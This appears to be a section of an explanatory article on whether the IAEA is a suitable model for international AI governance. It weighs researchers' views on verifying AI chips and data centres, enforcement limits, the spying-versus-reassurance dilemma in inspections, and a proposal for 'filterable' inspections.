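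### Is the IAEA a good model?

Politicians and AI executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a possible model for governing AI. Researchers who have examined the comparison mostly accept some of the IAEA's methods but doubt that the whole institution would transfer to AI.

Baker, who is among the more optimistic, argues that the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips are ones that states have managed in nuclear arms control, provided they prepare. They would need ways to inspect hardware without exposing the data on it, and an early, incomplete system that they could strengthen quickly. Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that AI agreements similar to past agreements on civilian nuclear energy would be about as verifiable. However, they think states could not verify rules on what data centres compute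 today, but could after about five years of serious effort. A treaty that only counted chips would avoid that harder problem, but it would not cover how their owners used them.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, worries more about what happens after inspectors find a violation. The IAEA can report a state but cannot punish it. The OPCW can suspend a member's privileges, as it did with Syria in 2021, but it relies on the UN Security Council and individual governments for anything stronger. Russia blocked stronger action against Syria in the council. When the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil still thinks inspection provides valuable information, and suggests an AI agreement could succeed by buying time for safety research, even if it eventually broke down.

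Andersson Sundén and colleagues reject giving the work to the IAEA. They propose a new organisation that relies first on continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. They also doubt that fixed rules would last. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months.

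Better inspection may also make an agreement harder to reach. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to AI data centres. A state that fears spying will release less information, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

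Technical experts cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither country based its number on seismology alone. They failed to agree on a complete ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Governments negotiating over chip plants could have the same argument about whether inspectors must detect the loss of 1,000 chips or 10,000.

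Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Inspectors would collect only what they needed to judge compliance, and the inspected state could check what they had collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. In a fab, inspectors could count the chips without collecting the machine settings or most of the chip design. Yield would be harder to leave out, because anyone who knows how many processors a fab printed and how many it rejected can calculate it. It is also one of the figures a chipmaker most wants to hide from competitors.
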